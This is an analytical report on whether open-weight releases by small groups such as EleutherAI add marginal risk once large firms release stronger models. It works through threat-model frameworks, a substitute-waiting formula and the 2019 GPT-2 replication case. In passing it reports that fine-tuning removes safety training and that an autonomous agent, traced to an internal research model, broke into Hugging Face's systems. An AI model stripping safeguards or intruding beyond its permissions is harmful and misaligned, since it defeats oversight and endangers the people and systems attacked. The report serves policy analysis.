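# Do small groups' open AI models still add risk once large firms release stronger ones?

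## The argument and the models it concerns

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and other large firms publish such models, as do non-profit institutes, universities and volunteer groups with a tiny fraction of the firms' money and computing power. Critics of open release fear that people will use the models to run scams, make sexual images of real people, hack computers or get help with biological weapons, and they point out that nobody can take a model back once it is public.

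A common defence of the smaller groups, the replacement argument, is that their releases add almost nothing to these dangers because anyone who wants to do harm can already download a stronger model from a large firm. This looks hard to dispute for a modest chatbot published at the end of 2026. It looks much weaker for the image generator that academics, volunteers and a start-up released in 2022, when no large firm offered a comparable download, or for a biology model that does something no chatbot does.

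### What a release hands over

At bottom, a language model is a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are the weights. Training sets them: a computer starts from random values and nudges them, over and over, until the model predicts its training text well. From then on the weights determine which output the model produces for a given input, so whoever has the file of weights has the model. (People also say "parameters", which in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers the weights and some other learned numbers. In practice the two words are interchangeable.)

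A company that keeps its weights private sells access through its own servers. It sees each request, and it can filter inputs and outputs and ban customers. A person who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the user can switch off any filter the developer ships with the model. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can add skills, and it can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

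Researchers are working on models that resist this treatment, so far with limited success. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo such protections. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakens a model's safety training, so the damage can be accidental.

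Licences set some terms for using open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, contrasts DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence with Meta's custom licences, which forbid certain uses. Courts have not yet tested many of these conditions. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, provided the developer can find out who broke its terms and how.

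A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the ability to recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could delete its own copy and make the model harder to find, but every other existing copy would still work.

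The same permanence applies to substitutes, meaning other models or tools good enough for the use in question, and this helps the replacement argument. Once a large firm has published a strong substitute, it stays available, so the baseline (what people could already do before a later release) does not fall.

### Open-weight and fully open

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Large firms rarely release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert classes Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2 and SmolLM from Hugging Face as fully open, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between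 because much of their data is published, but not all. People also use the term "open source" loosely. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, calls its Kimi K3 model "open-source", while Lambert classes the Kimi models as open weights only.

Scientists need the extra material for some research. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of a researcher studying how biases pass from data into a model, who has to compare the training data with the model itself. A stronger model from Meta therefore cannot replace Pythia in this kind of work. It is much less clear whether any harmful use depends on the data and code in the same way.

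### The small trainers

"Small trainer" here means a non-profit, academic, volunteer or start-up group that trains models with far less money and compute than the large firms. They are a mixed lot:

- EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open, and is now a non-profit institute with 15 staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers.
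- BigScience was a research workshop with hundreds of participants, under Hugging Face's coordination, that published the language model BLOOM in July 2022.
- LAION is a German non-profit best known for its enormous lists of captioned web images, which the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used as training data.
- Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit in Seattle that publishes the OLMo language models.
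- Hugging Face is a company and runs the main website for downloading open models, but the models it trains itself are small and fully open.
- Universities and public bodies also train models, sometimes together. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Stability AI, Prime Intellect and Nous Research are borderline cases. As companies with investors, they formally belong with the commercial developers, but all three rely heavily on community work. Stability AI paid for much of the computing behind Stable Diffusion, while academics did most of the design and LAION supplied the data. Prime Intellect organises training runs across computers that different people and firms contribute over the internet. Nous Research started as volunteers who fine-tuned other people's models. Legal form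 is a poor guide anyway, since Moonshot AI is also a start-up and trains some of the largest open models in the world.

### Large firms' open releases since 2023

Small groups that published models in 2020 or 2021 could point to few existing substitutes. EleutherAI describes its early years as a time when almost no large models were public. This changed in 2023. The months below, up to August 2025, come from Lambert.

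- **February 2023:** Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers only, and someone leaked them within about a week.
- **July 2023:** Llama 2, this time with permission for most commercial uses.
- **September 2023:** Mistral 7B, from the French start-up Mistral AI, small enough for a single consumer graphics card.
- **July 2024:** Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters in its largest version.
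- **September 2024 and April 2025:** Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.
- **December 2024 and January 2025:** DeepSeek V3 and then R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- **August 2025:** gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **July 2026:** Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and published the weights on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
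- **October 2026:** Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. The announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), is dated 15 October.
- **November 2026:** Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, with weights out on 4 November.
- **December 2026:** Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models. It ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models. The lead Meta claimed for Muse Spark Open therefore lasted at most 47 days. Large firms now overtake each other this quickly, and few small trainers could hope to lead in general-purpose language models for even that long.

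### The replacement argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stronger open model exists when the small group publishes, or will exist very soon afterwards.
2. The stronger model serves every harmful use that the weaker one would serve.
3. The small group's release does not change what others do.
4. Therefore the release adds no marginal risk.

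Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing how much risk open models as a class add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. The replacement argument needs a narrower comparison, between one open model and everything already available, including other open models. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. They add that this does not make the studies wrong. It does not show that the models are harmless either, so neither defenders nor critics of small releases can use the missing evidence to support their case.

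If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows. The trouble is that each can fail separately.

The first premise is about timing and should be judged as of the day a model was released. EleutherAI's GPT-J is plainly redundant in December 2026, but it was published in 2021. The premise is tested by cases where a small group released a model before large firms released a comparable one, or may have: a student's copy of GPT-2 in 2019, EleutherAI's GPT-3-style models, and Stable Diffusion. BLOOM tests the words "very soon", since Meta and a Chinese university group published models of similar size within months of it.

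Models can't be ranked in a single order from weaker to stronger, as the second premise assumes. In tests that Amazon (2026) ran for the launch of Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering benchmark, 77.9 to 71.2, but scored far lower on a set of scientific computing tasks, 35.7 to 67.9. Models of different kinds can differ much more. A chatbot is a different tool from an image generator, and a general language model may not be able to replace one trained on protein or genome sequences. This report therefore tests the argument mainly on image models, biology models, and fully open language models, which come with data and code that large firms' releases mostly lack.

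Hardware also complicates this premise, but much less than it used to, because large firms publish small models as well. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 5.6 terabytes, so someone with one graphics card can't use it. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, from 2022, needs about 40 gigabytes by the same arithmetic, and less after compression. But Mozilla puts the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor 23 points below the top of a widely used capability index, which is a real drop, though the model is still capable. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, though these are expensive.

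The third premise is the hardest to check because it concerns small groups' influence on what came next. The relevant questions are whether EleutherAI and BigScience helped bring about the large firms' open releases, whether LAION's data made other image models possible, and whether training over the internet gives more groups the means to build their own models. Influence can also lower risk. The developers of the Deep Ignorance models removed text about biological threats from the training data, and if other developers copy that method, the release may do more good through them than through its own users.

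### Three positions

People who accept the whole argument think small groups' releases are redundant. They argue that someone who wants a language model for writing scam emails in December 2026 will use the most capable one that runs on their hardware, which is unlikely to come from a non-profit. Large firms' repeated releases since 2023 support this claim, as does the history of EleutherAI, which broadened its focus from publishing models to studying them as public access to large models improved. But the argument also depends on the third premise, which the existence of stronger models does not support.

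Others think that small groups' releases add risk by encouraging and enabling later ones, even if few people ever misuse the released model itself. On this view, one release makes the next look more acceptable (a norm effect) and leaves behind data, tools and skilled people that make the next one easier (ecosystem momentum). For example, EleutherAI says its testing software became the standard tool for measuring open models. If this is right, the replacement argument is partly circular, because the strong substitutes used to justify small releases today may exist partly as a result of earlier small releases.

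The usual reply is that the outcome was overdetermined, meaning several actors each did enough to cause it, so removing any one of them would change nothing. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had their own reasons to publish and might have done so even if EleutherAI had never existed. Momentum also brings benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model.

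A release can keep adding risk after somebody else publishes a substitute, because users may already have made derivative models by further training or modifying the original, and they may keep using them for years. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who already have those tools can keep using them after a large firm releases a better image generator. This is a difficulty for the view that a release matters only where the group is first, and adds risk only during the lead time before a substitute appears. Somebody with that view can think EleutherAI ran a real risk in 2021 and still see nothing to worry about in a similar model from 2024.

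## How to work out what one release adds

The replacement argument is about the difference between what people can do once a small group has published a model and what they could have done anyway. Kapoor and colleagues offer a checklist for estimating this difference. Commey (2026) offers a formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that also covers how long the difference lasts.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

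The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* deals with one kind of misuse at a time, and its steps come from threat modelling in computer security. One of the worked examples is digitally altered sexual images of people who did not consent to them:

1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
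2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram, running on older techniques, had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms can take images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates this. The software itself runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely.
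4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people with no skill in image editing can use it. A company that keeps its image model closed can enforce restrictions that users of an open one easily get round.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is unrealistic, but platforms can still remove models that someone has tailored for this purpose.
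6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For instance, better safeguards in future models do nothing about the models already in circulation.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences are hard to find. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security holes. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open one. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, so the incident is little evidence of open models' share of the risk, but an analyst would have to redo every step today.

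Of the seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, the four on targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence at the fourth step. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse material addressed all six steps at least in part. The biological study found that open language models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that information was also available online. Two experiments published in early 2024 found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. This evidence is also dated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

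The result of the fourth step depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones, so the framework can also handle a comparison with other open models. Zhang (2026) describes how OpenAI faced that comparison with gpt-oss in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the best open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By Zhang's account, OpenAI still concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, so it evidently did not consider similar scores on one test enough to settle the question.

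Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show how to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also doesn't account for time, which matters for the replacement argument. If nobody else offers anything similar on the day a model is released, a comparison made that day shows a large added risk, even if somebody will offer it a month later.

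### A formula for the waiting time

Commey's model follows one actor, which may be a lone fraudster, a company's security team or a state, and one use of an AI model. If nobody publishes the AI model, the actor has to wait for an adequate substitute. Commey treats the wait as random, with a constant rate λ (lambda) per year, so the chance of finding a substitute in the coming week is the same however long the actor has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ years, so λ is 1 if a substitute is expected in twelve months and 4 if one is expected in three months.

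At a constant rate, the chance that the actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Let q stand for the model's usefulness to this actor. Publication supplies q immediately. Without publication, the actor would have q at time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). On average, then, the release adds

q − q(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

at time t. This is the addition at a single date. To get a total over all dates, one can count the extra years of access and give later years less weight. A discount rate ρ (rho) gives a moment t years ahead the weight e^(−ρt). An actor with immediate access then has a discounted access time of 1/ρ. An actor who waits until time T has e^(−ρT)/ρ, and the average of this over all possible waits is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which Commey derives for the case without a release. The release adds the difference:

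1/ρ − λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) = 1/(λ + ρ)

Multiplying access time by q gives discounted usefulness. The table uses q = 1 and ρ = 0.35, a discount rate that Commey chose for illustration.

| Substitute if the group does not publish | λ | Added at 3 months | Added at 1 year | Discounted access added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never comes | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.86 years |
| Expected in 12 months | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.74 years |
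| Expected in 3 months | 4 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.23 years |
| Already available to the actor | no wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A substitute expected in twelve months still leaves 0.37 after a year because twelve months is only the average wait, and in 37% of cases the actor is still waiting at that point. If the substitute were certain to arrive at exactly twelve months, the release would add the full amount until then and nothing afterwards.

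The choice of date can also make a release look better or worse. For a release with a three-month lead, the addition never falls below 0.37 during those three months but is only 0.02 at one year, so someone defending the release can cite the later figure. A substitute that arrives later does not undo harm already done. This matters for Stable Diffusion, which for a time had no comparable open rival.

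### Why the wait differs between actors

Well-resourced attackers tend to have several routes to a substitute. They may steal a company's weights, train a copy on the outputs of a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign release. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Four routes with an expected wait of a year each give λ = 4 per year, so the expected wait for the first substitute is three months.

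Zhang describes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The first five plausibly affect λ, since a group with more money or skill has more routes available. Time mostly affects t, because a group prepared to work on a plot for three years loses little by getting a model six months late.

Opportunists are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not steal one or train their own. Commey sets their λ close to zero, so a release gives them nearly the full q. This assumes that no suitable model is already easy to download. Once a large firm publishes a model that a novice can run and that is capable enough for the misuse, opportunists have a substitute too.

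Defenders, such as hospital IT staff or the volunteers who maintain open software, face legal limits and often have small budgets. They may therefore wait longer for a substitute than the attackers they are worried about. If so, withholding a model hinders defence more than attack. Commey notes that the reverse can also happen. With λ = 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, and a model equally useful to both, a release adds 0.82 to the attackers after a year and 0.22 to the defenders. A model that is far more useful for attack than for defence can also favour attackers, even if they would have found a substitute quickly.

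None of these figures measures harm yet. To estimate harm, Commey multiplies each group's added capability by the harm or protection that a unit of it produces, and includes a penalty because nobody can withdraw the weights. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model doesn't change that state's capability and deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding it can still be the right choice if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage.

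### What counts as an adequate substitute

In Commey's model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, and whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. An AI model that finds security holes in code may be no good at carrying out an intrusion by itself.

Hardware also matters. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised chips for AI models), so K3 can't replace a small model that runs on one graphics card.

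Even an actor with suitable hardware may need time to get a model working. Commey allows for this delay, which can change the result a great deal because a slow adopter will often have found something else first. If an actor expects a usable substitute in three months but would need six months to put the newly published model to use, the release adds about ten days of discounted access at the table's discount rate, instead of nearly three months without the delay.

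Safeguards can prevent a stronger model from substituting for a weaker one, sometimes for users with legitimate purposes. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but its requests were refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, a weaker open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

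An attacker with some expertise can remove the safeguards from an open model, while an opportunist may give up at the first refusal. That difference is often temporary. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI (a social enterprise that works on AI safety) and Z.AI (a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models), divides possible users into four groups by resources. It points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users only have to download it. An opportunist's wait for a substitute can therefore end as soon as someone publishes a stripped model.

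### Assumptions and limits

Commey describes the results as elementary consequences of assuming that substitutes appear at a constant rate. That assumption is convenient but doubtful for AI models. As training gets cheaper and more groups learn how to do it, that rate should rise. An estimate of λ from a technology's early years would then be too low for later ones, and would make a release seem to matter for longer than it does.

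The model also treats actors as independent and leaves out events that affect all of them at once. Yet people usually get a substitute for an open AI model through such an event, when a large firm publishes one that everybody can download the same day. The formula can still describe each actor's average gain, but adding up actors as if their waits for a substitute were unrelated gives a misleading picture of how the risk changes over time.

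The formula also doesn't allow for partial substitutes. If an existing model does 80% of what a fraudster needs, we have to either count it as adequate or ignore it. A crude fix is to let q stand for only the remaining 20%, which works unless the whole fraud depends on that part.

Two omissions matter especially for small trainers. Commey holds the release of training data and code fixed, so the formula can't show what a fully open release adds beyond the weights. It also takes λ as given, although a release may change how soon others publish. If EleutherAI's models encouraged a firm to publish sooner, the substitute would have come later without them, and the observed gap understates their effect. A group may also drop its own project because someone else released first, which makes the observed gap too long. The next model's release date is therefore a starting point for estimating λ, but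 an analyst still has to ask why the model appeared then.

Nobody has measured λ for any of these actors. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag doesn't imply a λ of 2 or 3, because it is the gap between release dates rather than the time a given attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. Commey lists six quantities that still need measuring, including the number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable and the harm those attackers would do.

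Without such measurements, the answer depends largely on the numbers chosen. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and keeping the model under controlled access was best in 18.3%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when the ranges of assumed values were narrower and rose to 32.3% when they were wider. Commey warns against reading any of these shares as probabilities. The formula is most useful when an actor clearly has a substitute already or clearly has no prospect of one.

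### When small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues raise an objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which is that a series of increases can add up to a large rise in total risk even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5% over its level just before that release. A rule that accepts any increase of up to 5% would approve all ten, and the risk would end up 63% higher, because each release is compared with a baseline that the earlier ones have already raised.

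This objection applies to the claim people usually make, that a release adds *almost* nothing. It doesn't apply if a release adds exactly nothing, since ten such releases also add nothing. The objection also applies when earlier releases created the substitutes that later groups rely on. Commey notes that DeepSeek R1 made it quicker for several kinds of actor to obtain an adequate substitute. Any later release of a similar model therefore looks safer, although the world is no safer. And when several groups publish similar models within months of each other, as happened with BLOOM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B in 2022, each can cite the others' models as substitutes.

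It makes sense to judge total risk separately from each release's share of it. That share, the marginal risk, is how much the total would change if the group decided not to publish. Governments, platforms and the public have to judge whether the total risk is tolerable, and they can respond in ways unrelated to the latest release. For example, if open image models cause too much harm, a university would barely reduce it by withholding a redundant model, while removing abusive images faster might help much more.

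This seems right, but someone has to do the second assessment. Concordia AI and Z.AI say developers should do part of it by periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. A small developer can do that for its own models, but it can't make Meta or Alibaba do the same.

A group also needs to consider the total risk when it works out what its own release adds. In Commey's fuller model, harm can grow faster than the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, so the same addition does more damage when attackers are already well ahead. A release that would have been tolerable in a safer year may not be tolerable now, even if it adds the same capability.

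## A student's copy of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had built a copy and would put it online. A week later he decided against it. The copy was so poor that releasing it would have given people almost nothing they didn't already have. The only remaining question is how its release would have influenced other developers, which bears directly on the replacement argument's third premise.

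### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them over nine months. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's main worries, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), were fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company looked for signs of misuse between releases and let four outside research groups study the larger models. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute, examined how extremists might use GPT-2.

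The delay could last only until someone else published an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers chose to wait. Hugging Face wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The same month, researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 held back the largest version of Grover, a model they had built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it.

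The Grover team's restraint had large gaps. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, the team published its training code. It also gave the largest model to researchers who emailed to ask for it, after the lead author, Rowan Zellers, looked up their names on Google.

### Leahy's copy

Leahy described his project in a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, and had never worked with this type of model. Google gave him free use of its specialised AI chips through a programme for researchers, which Leahy told Shevlane was worth around $43,000. Google had a commercial reason to do this, since people who wrote code for its chips were less likely to switch to Nvidia's.

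OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 led some people to build substitutes sooner. The secrecy was part of the attraction for Leahy, who suspected the company of hoarding information out of greed and told Shevlane that copying something scary and off limits was "much cooler". The Grover team and two students at Brown University also built their own models, partly because OpenAI would not give them the access they wanted for research.

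In early June Leahy said he would publish the weights of his full-size copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. By then his training code was already public, as was a mid-sized model slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released.

OpenAI then helped him measure how good the copy was. The table gives perplexity on three standard collections of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A score of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words.

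| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy gave these figures in *Addendum*, a note he published alongside his change of mind. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but different training settings. He had also let training and test data mix, which made his early measurements unreliable. He doubted that the copy was as dangerous for generating text as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

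Leahy thought his model was still useful only as a starting point, because someone could train a good model from its weights with less computing than training one from scratch. He also thought its faults were easy to fix. Zellers largely agreed, telling Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mostly needed more data.

### The argument from precedent

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he announced his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with some of GPT-2's developers and Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy. Clark told him more about possible misuse, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but was still inclined to publish.

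Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris said that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about how developers would behave once they had much more powerful systems. He saw OpenAI's staged release as an early attempt to make caution normal, which a well-publicised copy would undercut. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that he did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm.

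Leahy (2019) published his reasons on 13 June in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He argued that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that developers need to have accepted some safety norms before then. One such norm is that a developer who is worried about a model can take time to study it without being ridiculed or losing out to a rival who publishes first. Other developers should respect the worry even if it later proves mistaken.

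The usual reasoning about marginal risk implies that publishing a copy worse than the models already available adds no risk. Shlegeris and Leahy could accept that and still object, because they thought the harm came from what other developers would learn from seeing someone ignore OpenAI's request.

Leahy called his decision not to release the model mostly symbolic. He said he wanted to signal good faith before somebody made a proper copy. Some readers at the time dismissed the decision as purely symbolic. Leahy had written a very long essay about the importance of releasing the model, which then turned out not to work well, and these readers thought a principled refusal was the least embarrassing way out. By Leahy's account, learning how weak the model was had tempted him to publish it and move on, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. We have only his word for that, but it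 fits the order of events, since OpenAI's concerns about misuse had not been enough to change his mind.

The better defence of Leahy's decision to withhold his copy is that a precedent is easiest to set when the stakes are low. He gave up very little, and so did everyone who might have used the copy. If developers wait for a dangerous model before they practise holding back, their first attempt will come when a mistake would do the most harm and the temptation to publish is strongest.

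But Leahy gave up little, so his restraint is also weak evidence that others would hold back when they had more to lose. A company with investors, or a researcher with a paper to publish, would give up far more than he did. Hugging Face's decision is weak evidence for a similar reason, because a person there told Shevlane that the company had assumed OpenAI would soon release the model anyway.

If developers defer to one another's worries, a company can slow down its competitors by saying that its model is dangerous, whether or not it is. Deferring also keeps the model from people who could work on defences. Zellers thought this was the greater danger, and his team had found that models like Grover could be adapted to detect machine-written news. Leahy's argument is strongest for a short delay that ends on a known date, since little is then lost even if the worry was groundless.

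### August to November 2019

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown, publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days earlier, OpenAI could still say that nobody had done so. With colleagues, they reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests and that training cost about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that two people with no experience of language modelling had now shown it wasn't. They also thought open models would help people detect generated text.

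Their release came 52 days after 1 July, the date Leahy had set for his. If his copy had matched GPT-2, releasing it on that date would have made the first equivalent model public 52 days earlier. His copy didn't match GPT-2, so releasing it could at most have saved someone some computing.

The Grover team had withheld its largest model, but its published code helped Gokaslan and Cohen produce the first good public copy of GPT-2. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, cites the Brown copy as a demonstration that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. The need for computing power was a real constraint, since the students, like Leahy, got theirs free from Google. But Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000.

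In September, the Grover team published its largest model, explaining that several other large language models were now public and that it saw little harm in adding its own. The team was applying the replacement argument about a month after the first substitute appeared. The same month, Salesforce, a large software company, released a 1.6-billion-parameter model called CTRL. Its researchers wrote that voluntary moratoriums by scientists were not an adequate way to govern misuse.

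OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. Larger models were already available, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also compared the full model with its previous release, the 774-million-parameter version. People in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller model's. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

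Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it delayed malicious actors from downloading a model comparable to the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. It is hard to say how much harm the delay prevented, because no misuse was observed.

### Effects on later behaviour

Little evidence suggests that Leahy's decision influenced other developers. Hugging Face and the Grover team held back before he did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk, but later released only a small version of its own model, saying it did so out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Nvidia withheld the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August, and an OpenAI employee said it did so to avoid bad publicity. These explanations suggest that AI21 and Nvidia were responding to OpenAI's warnings, which had received far more attention than Leahy's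 decision.

Google's reaction is the clearest effect on record, and it was hardly what Leahy wanted. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Google team supplying the chips was happy to help but asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's case had attracted too much attention. That attention had put Leahy in contact with Shlegeris, so if other developers also decided to release quietly, they became harder to persuade.

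Events after the Brown release partly support Leahy's fear about being the first to break the norm. The Grover team openly relied on other people's releases to justify its own, and it could probably have done so earlier if Leahy had published a good copy in July. Large companies were less affected, and neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have decided that the two students' release settled whether to publish models. Google withheld a chatbot model in January 2020, and Microsoft did not share the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model it announced the following month.

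Leahy may have influenced people nobody knows about, because quiet decisions not to publish leave few traces. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and not all of their reasons for keeping their models private are public. Shevlane tried and failed to interview the researchers behind several models that large companies withheld. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommended staged release. The idea lasted more because of OpenAI's experiment than because of Leahy's part in it.

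Even for Leahy, restraint in 2019 did not become a general rule against copying models that other developers had withheld. A little over a year after deciding not to publish, he co-founded EleutherAI to make an open version of GPT-3. By 2021 he was telling Shevlane that researchers with few resources needed such a model to study the risks of its successors. He had not necessarily abandoned his earlier view that worried developers should be given time. OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but it was selling access to GPT-3, so there was no announced release to wait for.

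## EleutherAI's GPT-3-style models, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights to itself and sold access. EleutherAI, which formed that July to copy it, never produced a model of GPT-3's full size, 175 billion parameters. It published four smaller models, and by the time the largest came out, in February 2022, Meta had already put a comparable one online. The second half of 2021 matters most for the replacement argument, because EleutherAI's GPT-J was then probably the best English text generator anybody could download.

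### The models and who paid for them

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021 in two sizes, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, after the files had been on its hard drives for months. In a jokey history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that its members saw GPT-Neo as practice for something far bigger and didn't expect people to care. People downloaded the models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times within a few months.

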